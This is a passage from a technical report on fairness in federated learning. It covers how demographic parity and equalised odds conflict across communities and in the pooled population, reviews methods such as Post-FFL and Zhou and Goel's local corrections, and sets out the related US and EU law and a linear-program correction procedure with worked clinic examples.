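For the insurance data, correcting only the global gap increased the average local gap by more than half, probably because the optimiser was not penalised for opposite gaps in different states that cancelled out. Correcting local gaps reduced the global gap a lot for the income and insurance data but only a little for the skin lesion data. These results are unsurprising given the theory, but they suggest that cancellation is a practical problem, since it occurred in ordinary datasets that were not built to produce it.

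### Which criteria can hold together

Whether the two criteria are incompatible in a pool depends on that pool's own base rates, which gives four cases. "Equal" below means that the two groups have the same base rate. The criteria are assumed to hold exactly.

| | Equal in the pooled population | Unequal in the pooled population |
|---|---|---|
| Equal inside every community | Both criteria locally and both globally, all at once | Both locally, but not both globally |
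| Unequal inside some communities | Both globally, but not both inside those communities | Neither pair. Either criterion alone can hold at both levels |

The 800/200 network is in the top right cell, where an informative classifier can meet three of the four criteria and the designer has some choice over which one to give up. If error rates are the same everywhere, only global demographic parity fails. Alternatively, both communities could select 41% of each group. Keeping J at 0.6 would then require true and false positive rates of 0.71 and 0.11 in community 1, and 0.89 and 0.29 in community 2. Global demographic parity and both local criteria would hold, but global equalised odds would fail because the two groups' global true positive rates would be 0.73 and 0.82.

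An example for the bottom left cell has two communities of the same size, each split equally between groups 0 and 1. In community 1 the base rates are 0.5 for group 0 and 0.2 for group 1, and in community 2 they are reversed, so both groups have a pooled base rate of 0.35. A classifier with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for both groups in both communities meets both global criteria and local equalised odds. However, the groups' selection rates differ by 0.18 within each community, which the pooled figures don't show.

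In the bottom right cell, using the same error rates everywhere gives equalised odds at both levels, and using the same selection rate everywhere gives demographic parity at both levels.

When the criteria allow slack, the ceiling on J from the single-pool case applies to each pool separately. In the 800/200 network, a slack of 0.05 on each global criterion limits the pooled J to 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.56, slightly below the classifier's 0.6, while the local criteria impose no limit. A network of K communities has K + 1 ceilings to calculate, one for each community and one for the pooled network.

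### Separate rules for separate communities

Letting each community use its own cutoff, correction probabilities or model gives a designer more freedom, but it cannot remove a global conflict. Duan and colleagues let the decision rule depend on the community, as does *LoGoFair* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

The proof treats the whole network as a single pool and lets Ŷ be the final decision for each person, however the communities arrive at it. The identity that links a group's selection rate to its base rate and error rates follows from counting people, so it holds whether the communities share one rule or use different ones, and whether or not the rules involve chance. So if global equalised odds holds, the global selection gap is still the pooled base-rate gap times the pooled J. Separate rules can change J but not the pooled base rates. If those rates differ between groups, both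 global criteria can hold exactly only when the pooled J is zero.

The pooled J can be zero even when each community's rule is informative. In the 800/200 network, suppose community 1 gives a yes to 70 of its 400 positives in group 0 and to none of its negatives. Community 2 gives a yes to all 40 of its positives in group 0 and to 140 of its 160 negatives. Each rule gives a yes to a larger share of positives than of negatives. Yet across the network, 110 of 440 positives and 140 of 560 negatives get a yes, which is 25% of each. Rules for group 1 can reach the same 25% rates, and both global criteria then hold exactly.

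This is a poor solution because it gives the most positive decisions where the fewest people need them. Community 1 turns away 330 of its 400 positives in group 0. Across the whole network, the solution does no better than a lottery that picks a quarter of each group.

### Hamman and Dutta's decomposition

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, instead measure disparity using *mutual information*, the amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This lets them separate unfairness present at both the global and local levels from unfairness that appears at only one. Their global disparity is the mutual information between a person's group and the decision. It is zero exactly when global demographic parity holds, and with two equal-sized groups it reaches 1 bit when the decision reveals the group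 completely. Their local disparity is the average of the same quantity within each community, weighted by community size.

They then split these into three parts, none of which can be negative:

global disparity = unique + redundant

local disparity = unique + masked

*Unique disparity* is information about the group that is in the decision but not in the community. *Redundant disparity* is information about the group that is in both. *Masked disparity* is information about the group that appears only when the decision and the community are considered together. Hamman and Dutta define unique disparity as the smallest local disparity among all joint distributions of group, decision and community that preserve the relationship between group and decision and the relationship between group and community. Subtracting unique disparity from global disparity gives redundant disparity, and subtracting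 it from local disparity gives masked disparity.

Their examples use two banks, with equal numbers of men and women overall.

| Lending rule | Unique | Redundant | Masked | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both banks have the same gender mix, approve every man and reject every woman | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One bank, with 90% men, approves everyone. The other, with 90% women, rejects everyone | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
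| Both banks have the same gender mix. One approves only men and the other only women | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Simpson's paradox in the 800/200 network is a case of purely redundant disparity, with a global disparity of about 0.009 bits and a local disparity of zero. Hamman and Dutta also prove an upper bound on the selection gap for a given global disparity. Here the bound is 0.110, close to the true gap of 0.108.

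The main results follow from the two sums. Removing all local disparity reduces the unique and masked parts to zero, so any remaining global disparity is redundant. A locally fair model is therefore also globally fair exactly when the redundant part is zero, which is certain if every community has the same group mix. Likewise, a globally fair model can still have masked disparity. The results also cover models that each community has adapted, because the community can be an input to the rule.

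Hamman and Dutta use the same quantities to find the best accuracy any method could reach. They fix the joint distribution of group, community and true outcome, then search all possible decisions for the lowest error within set limits on global and local disparity. The problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the true optimum, and it needs only summary statistics from the communities. Accuracy trades off mainly against global fairness when redundant disparity dominates, and mainly against local fairness when masked disparity dominates. On census income data with a deliberately uneven split, most of the disparity was masked, but a noticeable part was redundant. The search allows a perfect classifier unless the designer restricts it to corrections of an existing model, so its accuracy estimates can be far too optimistic.

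The decomposition helps diagnose whether local corrections could fix a global problem, but it calls for caution for two reasons. First, bits are hard to compare between communities. A bank that approves every man and no woman has a disparity of 1 bit if half its customers are men, but only 0.47 bits if a tenth are, although the selection gap is 1 in both cases. A low figure can thus hide severe treatment of a small local minority. Second, Hamman and Dutta develop their theorems for demographic parity. They note that equalised odds has an equivalent measure, which conditions on the true outcome, but the decomposition does not address the conflict between the two criteria.

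### Which differences between communities matter

"Heterogeneity" in federated learning can mean almost any difference between communities. Only some of these differences affect whether demographic parity and equalised odds conflict, or whether local and global fairness figures match.

The pooled conflict in the example arises only because the communities differ in both group mix and base rate, with one group concentrated where positives are common. Suppose only the group mix differed, with 800 people from group 0 and 200 from group 1 in community 1, the reverse in community 2, and a base rate of 0.35 everywhere. The pooled base rate would then be 0.35 for both groups. If only the base rates differed, at 0.5 and 0.2, and both communities had 500 people from each group, the pooled rates would again be equal.

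If one group has a higher base rate than the other inside a community, that alone makes demographic parity and equalised odds conflict there, whatever the rest of the network looks like. The conflict can be invisible in the pooled figures when different groups have the higher base rate in different communities, as in the network with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 swapped.

The link also affects whether local fairness implies global fairness. If communities have the same group mix, local demographic parity guarantees global demographic parity, but the same isn't true of equalised odds, because a group's global true positive rate depends on how its positives are spread across communities. In the swapped network, both communities have the same group mix, but five-sevenths of group 0's positives are in community 1, compared with two-sevenths of group 1's. If the classifier's true positive rate were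 0.9 for both groups in community 1 and 0.7 for both in community 2, the global rates would be 0.84 for group 0 and 0.76 for group 1. For equalised odds, the guarantee requires the group mix among positives to be the same in every community, and likewise the group mix among negatives. Similarly, for equal opportunity, Wang and colleagues' measure of heterogeneity compares the groups' numbers of positives instead of their total numbers.

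Differences in features, such as older patients or another brand of scanner, matter only if they change the classifier's selection or error rates. Community size cannot create a conflict by itself, but it can make an existing one larger or smaller. If community 2 were ten times larger, the pooled base-rate gap in the 800/200 network would fall from 0.18 to 0.08. A global criterion can also stop holding when communities grow or shrink. Wang and colleagues prove that, when group mixes differ between communities, a model meets a global criterion for every possible set of community sizes only if the rate in question is the same for both groups and in all communities.

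Researchers often simulate a network by dividing one dataset into communities with different group mixes. Zhang and colleagues do this in some of their *FedFACT* experiments, drawing each community's mix from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares. If such a split is random within each group, the group's base rate is the same in every community apart from sampling noise. A single shared classifier then has the same selection and error rates for that group everywhere, so its local and global gaps agree. An uneven mix can still make training harder, since a community with few members of a group has little data for measuring or correcting that group's gap. Duan and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy grows as the mixes diverge. But results from a split by group alone are weak evidence about real hospitals or states, where base rates usually differ as well.

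## Choosing which criteria to enforce, at which level and how strictly

Once a designer knows the base-rate gaps in each community and in the pooled population, they must still decide whether to enforce fairness globally, locally or both, how strictly to enforce each criterion, whether to give every community the same slack, and who sets these numbers. Two examples illustrate these choices. One is a network of independent hospitals that share a model for referring patients, and the other is a single lender whose state branches share a model for approving loans.

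### Global, local or both

The choice between local and global criteria depends partly on who is responsible for the decisions. Each hospital decides about its own patients and answers for the results, so a local criterion fits. If one body, such as a public health service, is responsible for all the hospitals, a global criterion is also useful because it detects gaps that arise when groups are concentrated in different places. The lender is one company, and a regulator is likely to look at all its applicants together, so a global criterion is the obvious starting point. Using only a global criterion is risky, though, because opposite gaps in different states can cancel out.

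Enforcing the criteria both globally and locally is safest in theory, but small communities often can't measure a local gap precisely. If about 70% of ill patients get a referral, a hospital needs roughly 650 ill patients in each group to estimate the gap in true positive rates to within 0.05. With 50 in each group, the margin of error is 0.18. A sensible arrangement is a tight limit on the global gap, with local limits that are looser where there are few records.

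### Which criterion gets the tighter slack

The ceiling on J depends on the sum of the two slacks, so moving slack from one criterion to the other changes who gets the positive decisions but not how informative the classifier can be.

To keep a J of 0.45 in both groups, the clinic needs slacks that add up to 0.135. If all of it is parity slack, the clinic can use the corrected classifier, which refers 37.5% of group A and 24% of group B. If all of it is odds slack, the clinic can refer 37.5% of each group by lowering the cutoff for group B, assuming J stays at 0.45 when the cutoff moves. This raises group B's true positive rate from 0.60 to 0.735 and its false positive rate from 0.15 to 0.285, so about 3 more ill people and 11 more healthy people are referred per 100 members of group B.

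This may be a good trade-off for a hospital, since a needless referral usually wastes an appointment, while a missed illness can do much more harm. For the lender, a wrong approval is a loan the borrower can't repay, which hurts both. The lender therefore has a stronger reason to want equal error rates, but it has worse data for checking them because it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. A tight slack on equalised odds would give false precision unless the lender approves a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse.

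### One slack for all communities or one each

Using the same slack for every community is easy to explain and stops any of them from choosing a lax standard to protect its accuracy. But it limits predictive performance much more in some communities than in others, because the upper bound on J falls as the base-rate gap grows.

The network could instead choose a target J and give each hospital enough slack to reach it. But the hospitals whose groups differ most would then get the most slack, and these may be where patients most need protection. The lender would have a harder time defending separate standards, since applicants in different states could face different rules from the same company.

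Zhou and Goel, in *Fairness Is Not Universal*, reject the idea of a single standard. Communities may serve different populations, answer to different regulators and define protected groups differently. Zhou and Goel propose that the communities train a shared model by federated averaging with no fairness constraint, and that each community then correct its own copy using its own records. Each can choose its own criterion, protected attribute and strictness, or skip the correction.

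They tested two kinds of correction. The first adjusts the model's outputs using the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, with each community computing its own correction probabilities. The second retrains only the last layer of the neural network, with a penalty for gaps in error rates. They compared both with plain federated averaging and with FairFed, which gives more weight during training to communities whose local fairness figure is close to the global one.

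Zhou and Goel divided each of four datasets among four simulated communities, at three levels of unevenness: Adult (income, by sex), Compas (reoffending, by race), 15,766 heart recordings (normal or not, by age over 60) and 73,669 chest X-rays (fluid around the lungs, by sex). The target in every community was equalised odds, and the reported gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates on held-out records. These results are for the most uneven split, with the average gap before the slash and accuracy after it. For the two medical datasets, accuracy is balanced accuracy (the mean of the true positive and true negative rates).

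| Data | No correction | FairFed | Output correction | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 0.418 / 0.670 | 0.378 / 0.674 | 0.088 / 0.610 | – |
| Adult | 0.193 / 0.847 | 0.158 / 0.833 | 0.060 / 0.821 | – |
| Heart recordings | 0.342 / 0.790 | 0.308 / 0.780 | 0.044 / 0.684 | 0.299 / 0.803 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.061 / 0.846 | 0.031 / 0.840 | 0.039 / 0.844 | 0.037 / 0.850 |

The output correction reduced large gaps far more than the other methods did, but it also made predictions less accurate. For the heart recordings, average J fell from 0.58 to 0.37, calculated from balanced accuracy, which equals (1 + J) / 2. For Compas with a nearly even split, accuracy fell from 67% to 60%. Always predicting no reoffence would give about 53%, so the correction removed about half of the shared model's advantage over that baseline. An earlier version of the work, Zhou and Goel's *A Post-Processing-Based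 Fair Federated Learning Framework* (2025), described the accuracy loss as minimal. The later version calls the loss significant and the corrections partial remedies, which fits the results better.

The output correction targets a gap of zero on each community's training records, but average gaps of 0.04 to 0.09 remained on held-out records, so a much tighter slack would have meant little here. At a medium level of unevenness, one community's gap on the X-rays even rose, from 0.056 to 0.080. When Zhou and Goel tried a still more uneven split of Compas, one community had nobody in one combination of group and outcome, so it couldn't measure equalised odds.

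With this method, communities never send group information to the server, and the whole process took 30 seconds on the Adult dataset, compared with 78 seconds for FairFed.

Correcting within each community gives up control of the global criteria. Zhou and Goel report each community's gap and the average, but not the pooled gap. Each community ends up with its own pair of error rates, so equalised odds can fail across the network even when it holds in every community. Demographic parity suffers too. About 56% of the younger patients in the heart data have a normal recording, against 23% of the older ones, so with a nearly even split, the corrected J of 0.29 implies a gap in selection rates of around 0.10 in each community. If one hospital corrects for sex and another for age, there is no shared global criterion to check.

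### Who decides

No community can meet a global criterion alone, so somebody with authority over all of them has to set the global slack. The lender's head office can do this, but independent hospitals need an agreement. Each hospital knows its own patients and legal duties best, which favours letting it set its local slack, but it also loses accuracy when the slack is small, so it has a reason to choose a large one. As a compromise, the agreement could set a maximum local slack and let each hospital choose a smaller one. The network should then measure the global gap again, because a stricter local correction can widen it.

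Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, in *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), argue that most researchers in this field optimise narrow metrics without asking whom those metrics protect. They annotated 121 papers and found that many define fairness between a server and its clients, even though a "client" may be a whole hospital and the harm falls on its patients. Fewer than 10% of the papers tested their methods on data from the field where the methods would be used, and most divided a standard dataset such as Adult or Compas into artificial communities. Some methods reward communities for contributing more to the shared model, which can give a worse model to a hospital whose patients are unusual.

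For example, banks that share a fraud-detection model might want it to work equally well for each bank and to treat customer groups equally within each bank. They might also want to reward banks that contribute useful data. These aims conflict, since rewarding contributions may penalise a bank that serves a minority population.

The criticism of artificial communities applies to Zhou and Goel's experiments too. Taik and colleagues concede that sorting the papers took judgement, and their framework won't tell a designer whether to choose a slack of 0.05 or 0.10. Still, a builder can answer many of their questions in writing before training starts:

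| Question | Hospital network | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Whom could the model harm? | Ill patients it doesn't refer, and healthy ones who go through needless tests | Reliable applicants it refuses, and borrowers who default |
| Which communities might drop out of training? | Small clinics without technical staff | Branches with few loans |
| Whose records dominate the average? | The largest hospital's | The busiest state's |
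| Who checks the results, and on what? | Each hospital, on later diagnoses | Head office, on repayment records |

Taik and colleagues also want the people a system affects to help design it. For the hospitals, that could mean putting patients on the committee that sets the slack.

### Which rates the law looks at

Under the four-fifths guideline for hiring, in place since 1978, US federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The guideline applies to employment, not to medical referrals or loans, but researchers often borrow it. The clinic's classifier would fail, with a ratio of 0.24 / 0.50 = 0.48. The 800/200 network would pass inside each community, where the ratio is 1, but fail in the pooled population, where it is 0.77.

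The four-fifths guideline limits the ratio between selection rates, while a parity slack limits the difference between them. When the highest selection rate is 50%, the guideline allows a gap of 10 percentage points, but when it is 5%, the guideline allows a gap of only 1 point. A designer who wants to meet the guideline should therefore set the parity slack at a fifth of the highest selection rate.

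The guideline may not last. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional, as Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. *Disparate impact* claims challenge practices that harm a group, without requiring proof of intent. The office would limit these claims to cases where the effects suggest intentional discrimination. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Anyone who relies on the guideline should check whether the withdrawal has taken effect.

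Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the disparate impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act still cover AI hiring tools. In a disparate impact case, a plaintiff can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, and the Office of Legal Counsel wants that alternative to be equally effective for the employer. An employer that has worked out how much accuracy it would lose at each slack value already has much of the relevant evidence.

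The Dutch human rights institute's test for profiling systems also compares selection rates, to detect indirect discrimination on grounds of race and nationality. Bargh and colleagues argue that demographic parity is the wrong test where only error rates matter, and give judicial decisions as an example. The dispute over Compas, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, was largely about error rates. Critics found that it wrongly flagged African-American defendants as high risk more often than Caucasian ones. Comparing error rates requires data on what actually happened. Loan repayment records provide this, but past hiring decisions may not, because they can contain the bias that the test should detect.

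The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data and correct it, but it doesn't specify a fairness metric. These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The deadline for a lender that scores people's creditworthiness is 2 December 2027.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, added Article 4a, on the use of sensitive data to correct bias, to the AI Act. Under the text in *AI Act Documents*, providers of high-risk systems may process such data "exceptionally" and only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and they must restrict re-use,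 keep the data secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The permission now extends to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, so it can cover a hospital that corrects a shared model itself. Under EU data protection law, sensitive data includes ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age, so a lender that corrects only for sex or age doesn't need this permission.

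### Whether the decision rule may use the protected group

Correction probabilities differ by group, so the system has to know each person's group whenever it makes a decision, which is a legal problem in several settings. Since 1991, US law has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs by race, religion or sex. US credit rules bar lenders from considering race or sex when evaluating creditworthiness, and limit when lenders can ask about either. In the EU, treating someone less favourably because of ethnic origin is direct discrimination, with narrow exceptions such as positive action. The clinic's correction cancels one in four of group A's referrals, and if the groups were ethnic, any of those patients could complain of discrimination.

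Article 4a doesn't clearly solve this, because it is better suited to a one-off correction, after which the provider deletes the data, than to a rule that needs every new patient's ethnicity indefinitely.

Leaving group membership out of the correction makes decisions much less informative if the rule can use only the classifier's answer. The clinic would have to apply the same correction probabilities, p and q, to everyone, which would multiply every gap between the groups by p − q. To bring the gap in true positive rates from 0.20 down to 0.05, p − q must be 0.25, which lowers J to 0.15 in group A and 0.11 in group B. With separate probabilities for each group, the clinic could equalise the error rates exactly and keep a J of 0.45 in both. A rule that ignored group membership but also used the health data might do better than one limited to the classifier's answer, and a community can still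 use group membership to train or audit a model that doesn't see it at decision time. Setting rules by hospital instead of by group also avoids using the attribute directly, but where nearly all of a hospital's patients belong to one group, the hospital is a proxy for it.

### One criterion or relaxed versions of both

Enforcing a single criterion takes fewer resources than enforcing both, and it is easier to explain and to match to a legal test. Equalised odds suits a system with reliable outcome records, while demographic parity is the only one of the two that can be enforced where nobody records outcomes.

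The argument for enforcing relaxed versions of both criteria is that each covers a weakness of the other. Demographic parity limits differences in selection rates without relying on recorded outcomes, while equalised odds limits differences in error rates, which rules out careless selection from one group.

Whether it is worth enforcing both criteria depends on the base-rate gap. For a J of 0.5, the two slacks must add up to at least 0.065 for Compas by race, which leaves room for two fairly strict limits. For Adult by marital status they must add up to at least 0.19, or nearly 0.10 each if split evenly. Limits that wide may protect few people, particularly when selection rates are low. A classifier that selects 15% of one group and 6% of another is within a demographic parity slack of 0.10, but its selection ratio of 0.4 is far below the four-fifths threshold. In a case like that, it seems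 better to enforce only the criterion that matches the likely harm and publish the gap on the other.

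## Collecting counts and solving the linear program

Once the communities have agreed on their slacks, a server can calculate the correction probabilities by solving a *linear program*, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints. The server needs one confusion table from each community.

### The procedure

Duan and colleagues set out the basic procedure in 2024 as a method called Post-FFL. With one change, in step 2, it goes like this:

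1. The communities train a shared model by federated averaging, with no fairness constraint.
2. Each community runs the finished model on records that it kept out of training. It sorts these records by the model's answer, the true outcome and the protected group, which gives eight counts. It divides each count by the number of records and uploads the eight proportions.
3. The server multiplies each community's proportions by that community's share of all the records in the network. It now has every local confusion table and, by adding them up, the pooled one.
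4. The server builds the linear program from these tables and the agreed slacks, and solves it.
5. The server sends each community four correction probabilities, a p and a q for each group, and the community applies them to every later decision.

The whole correction takes one upload of eight proportions and one download of four numbers. The proportions add up to 1, so any one of them can be calculated from the other seven. A community can add noise to them before uploading, which protects privacy but makes the correction less precise.

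Post-FFL used the training records in step 2. A model usually does better on records it has trained on, so this makes the error rates look lower than they will be in use. In their 2025 paper on local and global fairness, Duan and colleagues instead used a separate validation set containing a fifth of each community's records.

To apply the correction, the community draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each person. If the model's answer is yes, the final answer is yes when the number is at most p. If the model's answer is no, the threshold is q instead. Two patients with identical records can therefore get different answers. A patient who returns a week later could also get a new draw, but the clinic can prevent this by tying the number to the patient's identifier.

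### Writing the program for both criteria

For each group in each community, let TP, FP, FN and TN be the shares of all the network's records that are true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. The quantity to maximise is the accuracy of the corrected decisions:

accuracy = Σ [p × TP + q × FN + (1 − p) × FP + (1 − q) × TN]

The sum runs over both groups in all K communities. Each group in each community has its own p and q, so there are 4K variables.

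The constraints require three rates for each group. The sums in these formulas run over the communities in the pool, so each sum has only one term for a local criterion.

selection rate = Σ [p × (TP + FP) + q × (FN + TN)] / Σ [TP + FP + FN + TN]

true positive rate = Σ [p × TP + q × FN] / Σ [TP + FN]

false positive rate = Σ [p × FP + q × TN] / Σ [FP + TN]

Each pool then gets three two-sided rows:

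−parity slack ≤ selection rate of group 0 − selection rate of group 1 ≤ parity slack

−odds slack ≤ true positive rate of group 0 − true positive rate of group 1 ≤ odds slack

−odds slack ≤ false positive rate of group 0 − false positive rate of group 1 ≤ odds slack

The program has three rows for the pool covering the whole network and three for each of the K community pools, or 3(K + 1) in total. Every p and q must lie between 0 and 1. For 50 states, that is 200 variables and 153 rows, which is a small problem for a standard solver. If a community has no ill patients in one group, the designer has to drop its local row for true positive rates.

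The constraints are linear because the correction doesn't change their denominators, which are the numbers of people, ill people and healthy people. Predictive parity, which requires a yes to be equally reliable in both groups, doesn't give a linear constraint, because its denominator is the number of yeses, which the correction changes. The four-fifths guideline adds two linear constraints, which require each group's selection rate to be at least 0.8 times the other's. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) makes the general point that a linear program gives the best correction of this kind, and that further criteria of the right form only add linear constraints to it.

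With one community, exact equalised odds and no demographic parity constraints, the linear program is the four-variable program of Hardt and colleagues. A solution always exists, as it does for a single pool of data.

### A worked example with one community

Take a clinic with 500 patients in each group. Half of group 0 and 30% of group 1 are ill, and the model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. The clinic uploads these eight proportions:

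| | Group 0, ill | Group 0, healthy | Group 1, ill | Group 1, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer is yes | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Model's answer is no | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Putting them into the formula for accuracy gives

accuracy = 0.60 + 0.15 p₀ − 0.15 q₀ + 0.05 p₁ − 0.25 q₁

The 0.60 is the accuracy of rejecting everyone. Keeping all of group 0's yeses adds 0.20 of correct answers and 0.05 of wrong ones, a net gain of 0.15. Turning all of group 1's noes into yeses would fix 0.03 and spoil 0.28, a net loss of 0.25. The three differences that the slacks limit are

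selection rate: 0.50 p₀ + 0.50 q₀ − 0.38 p₁ − 0.62 q₁

true positive rate: 0.8 p₀ + 0.2 q₀ − 0.8 p₁ − 0.2 q₁

false positive rate: 0.2 p₀ + 0.8 q₀ − 0.2 p₁ − 0.8 q₁

The table gives the best solution under different constraints. In all of them q₀ is 0, so group 0 never gains a referral.

| Constraint | p₀ | p₁ | q₁ | Selection rates | J in each group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 / 0.38 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.800 |
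| Equalised odds exactly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 / 0.38 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.800 |
| Demographic parity exactly | 0.76 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.46 / 0.60 | 0.764 |
| Both exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.600 |
| Equalised odds exactly, parity slack 0.05 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.683 |
| Demographic parity exactly, odds slack 0.05 | 0.417 | 0.467 | 0.05 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.673 |
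| Both with slack 0.05 | 0.833 | 0.883 | 0.05 | 0.42 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.757 |

Enforcing equalised odds does not reduce accuracy because the model already meets it. Exact demographic parity reduces accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, and enforcing both criteria reduces it by 20 because the clinic then refers nobody. The base-rate gap is 0.20, so the earlier formula gives a ceiling on J of (0.05 + 0.05) / 0.20 = 0.50 in the last row and 0.25 in the two rows above it, and the solutions reach these ceilings exactly.

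The seemingly reasonable compromise in the last row reduces correct referrals in both groups, including group 1, which had the lower selection rate. Before the correction, the clinic refers 200 ill and 50 healthy patients from group 0, and 120 ill and 70 healthy patients from group 1. Afterwards, it refers about 167 ill and 42 healthy patients from group 0, and about 108 ill and 76 healthy patients from group 1.

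This happens because the two criteria have opposite effects on group 1's referrals. Group 0's true positive rate has fallen to 0.667, so the odds slack limits group 1's to 0.717, and the clinic must cancel some of group 1's referrals. The parity slack then stops group 1's selection rate from falling below 0.367, so the clinic must add some referrals at random. On average it cancels 22 referrals and adds 16 new ones, 14 of them for healthy people. This is hard to defend to anyone who thinks fairness should leave the worse-off group better off. It makes more sense to someone who doubts the records of who is ill, or who values equality between the groups for its own sake.

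Solvers also report a *shadow price* for each row, the accuracy gained per unit of extra slack. Here it is 1.67 for the selection rate, 0.65 for the true positive rate and 0.82 for the false positive rate. Raising the parity slack from 0.05 to 0.06 would therefore raise accuracy from 0.757 to 0.773, while raising the odds slack to 0.06 instead would raise it to 0.771. These figures would help a committee settle the second decimal place of a slack, but they hold only for small changes.

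### What counts as a cost

The example maximises accuracy, which treats a missed illness and a needless referral as equally bad. That choice determines who is worse off under demographic parity. To close the gap in selection rates, the clinic can cancel referrals in group 0 or add them in group 1. Cancelling lowers accuracy by 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30 per unit of selection rate, and adding lowers it by 0.25 / 0.62 = 0.40, so the solution cancels 60 referrals in group 0, including 48 for patients who are ill.

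If a missed illness is w times as bad as a needless referral, the gain from keeping yeses becomes w × TP − FP, and the gain from changing noes becomes w × FN − TN. Cancelling referrals is the better option only when w is below about 1.23. Above that, the best way to reach exact demographic parity is to keep all of group 0's referrals and add 60 in group 1. Few clinics would say that a missed illness is only 1.2 times as bad as a needless referral, so a clinic that leaves the objective at plain accuracy will probably get a correction it doesn't want.

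The 60 extra referrals include only about 6 patients who are ill, though. The clinic picks them at random from the 310 patients in group 1 whom the model turned down, because the correction uses only the model's yes-or-no decisions and not its confidence in them.

### Adding a second community

Suppose a second clinic joins with the same numbers of patients and the same error rates, but with the base rates reversed, so that 30% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 are ill. The program now has eight variables and nine two-sided rows.

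In the pooled records, both groups have a base rate of 0.40 and a selection rate of 0.44, and their error rates match. The uncorrected model meets both global criteria exactly, so enforcing them leaves accuracy at 0.800. Enforcing the local criteria lowers accuracy by as much as before. With local slacks of 0.05, each clinic has the same problem as in the single-clinic example, with the groups swapped in the second clinic, and accuracy is 0.757. With exact local criteria, it is 0.600.

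The reverse can also happen. In the 800/200 network described earlier, the model meets both local criteria, but group 0's global selection rate is 0.108 higher than group 1's.

Suppose the server enforces only global parity in that network, with a slack of 0.05. The solution that loses the least accuracy changes predictions only for group 0's members in community 2. The model predicts positive for 64 of them, of whom 32 are truly positive, so cancelling these predictions removes as many errors as it creates. The program can cancel 58 of the 64 and keep accuracy at 0.800. Only about 3 of the 40 true positives from group 0 in that community would then get a positive prediction, while group 1's true positives there would still have an 80% chance of one.

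Adding global equalised odds with a slack of 0.05 rules out this particular solution, because the global true positive rate would be 0.73 for group 0 and 0.80 for group 1. But only a local slack directly limits the gap inside community 2. The example also shows how enforcing a global criterion alone can make local gaps worse, as it did on the insurance data in the 2025 experiments.

### Post-FFL

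Duan and colleagues describe Post-FFL as the first use of post-processing to make federated learning fairer. Their program has the same 4K variables, but one constraint enforces global equal opportunity, and K more require each community's error rate to equal the average across communities. The second requirement is meant for public services, where decisions should be equally accurate in every neighbourhood.

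They prove that this program always has a solution, using a standard theorem about linear inequalities. A simpler argument is that a fair coin always satisfies the constraints, because it has a true positive rate of 0.5 in both groups and an error rate of 0.5 in every community. This also shows that accuracy in a community where the model works well may have to fall close to the level of a community where it works badly.

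Post-FFL was tested on three datasets. Adult has two communities, people with and without a PhD. Diabetes has seven, defined by how patients came to the hospital, and the protected group is African-American women over 60. HM10000, a set of about 10,000 images of skin lesions, has five communities defined by age. With both slacks at zero, the results on held-out records were:

| Data | Opportunity gap, before / after | Accuracy gap between communities, before / after | Accuracy, before / after |
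|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.10 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.85 / 0.75 |
| Diabetes | 0.07 / 0.02 | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.83 / 0.82 |
| HM10000 | 0.08 / 0.01 | 0.33 / 0.08 | 0.74 / 0.58 |

Both gaps shrank on every dataset, but accuracy fell sharply on two of them. About 76% of the people in Adult earn less than $50,000, so rejecting everyone would be slightly more accurate than the corrected model. Rejecting everyone would not have met the constraints, though, because most people with a PhD earn more than $50,000.

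Requiring equal accuracy across communities caused nearly all of the accuracy loss on Adult. In another run, with an exact equal opportunity constraint and a slack of 0.04 on the communities' error rates, accuracy was 84.1%, only 1.3 points below the uncorrected model, and the opportunity gap was 0.001. On a deliberately uneven split of the images, the uncorrected model's accuracy ranged from 27% to 93% across communities. After correction, accuracy was between 32% and 35% in all five communities. The worst-served community gained about 6 points, and the other four lost between 10 and 62.

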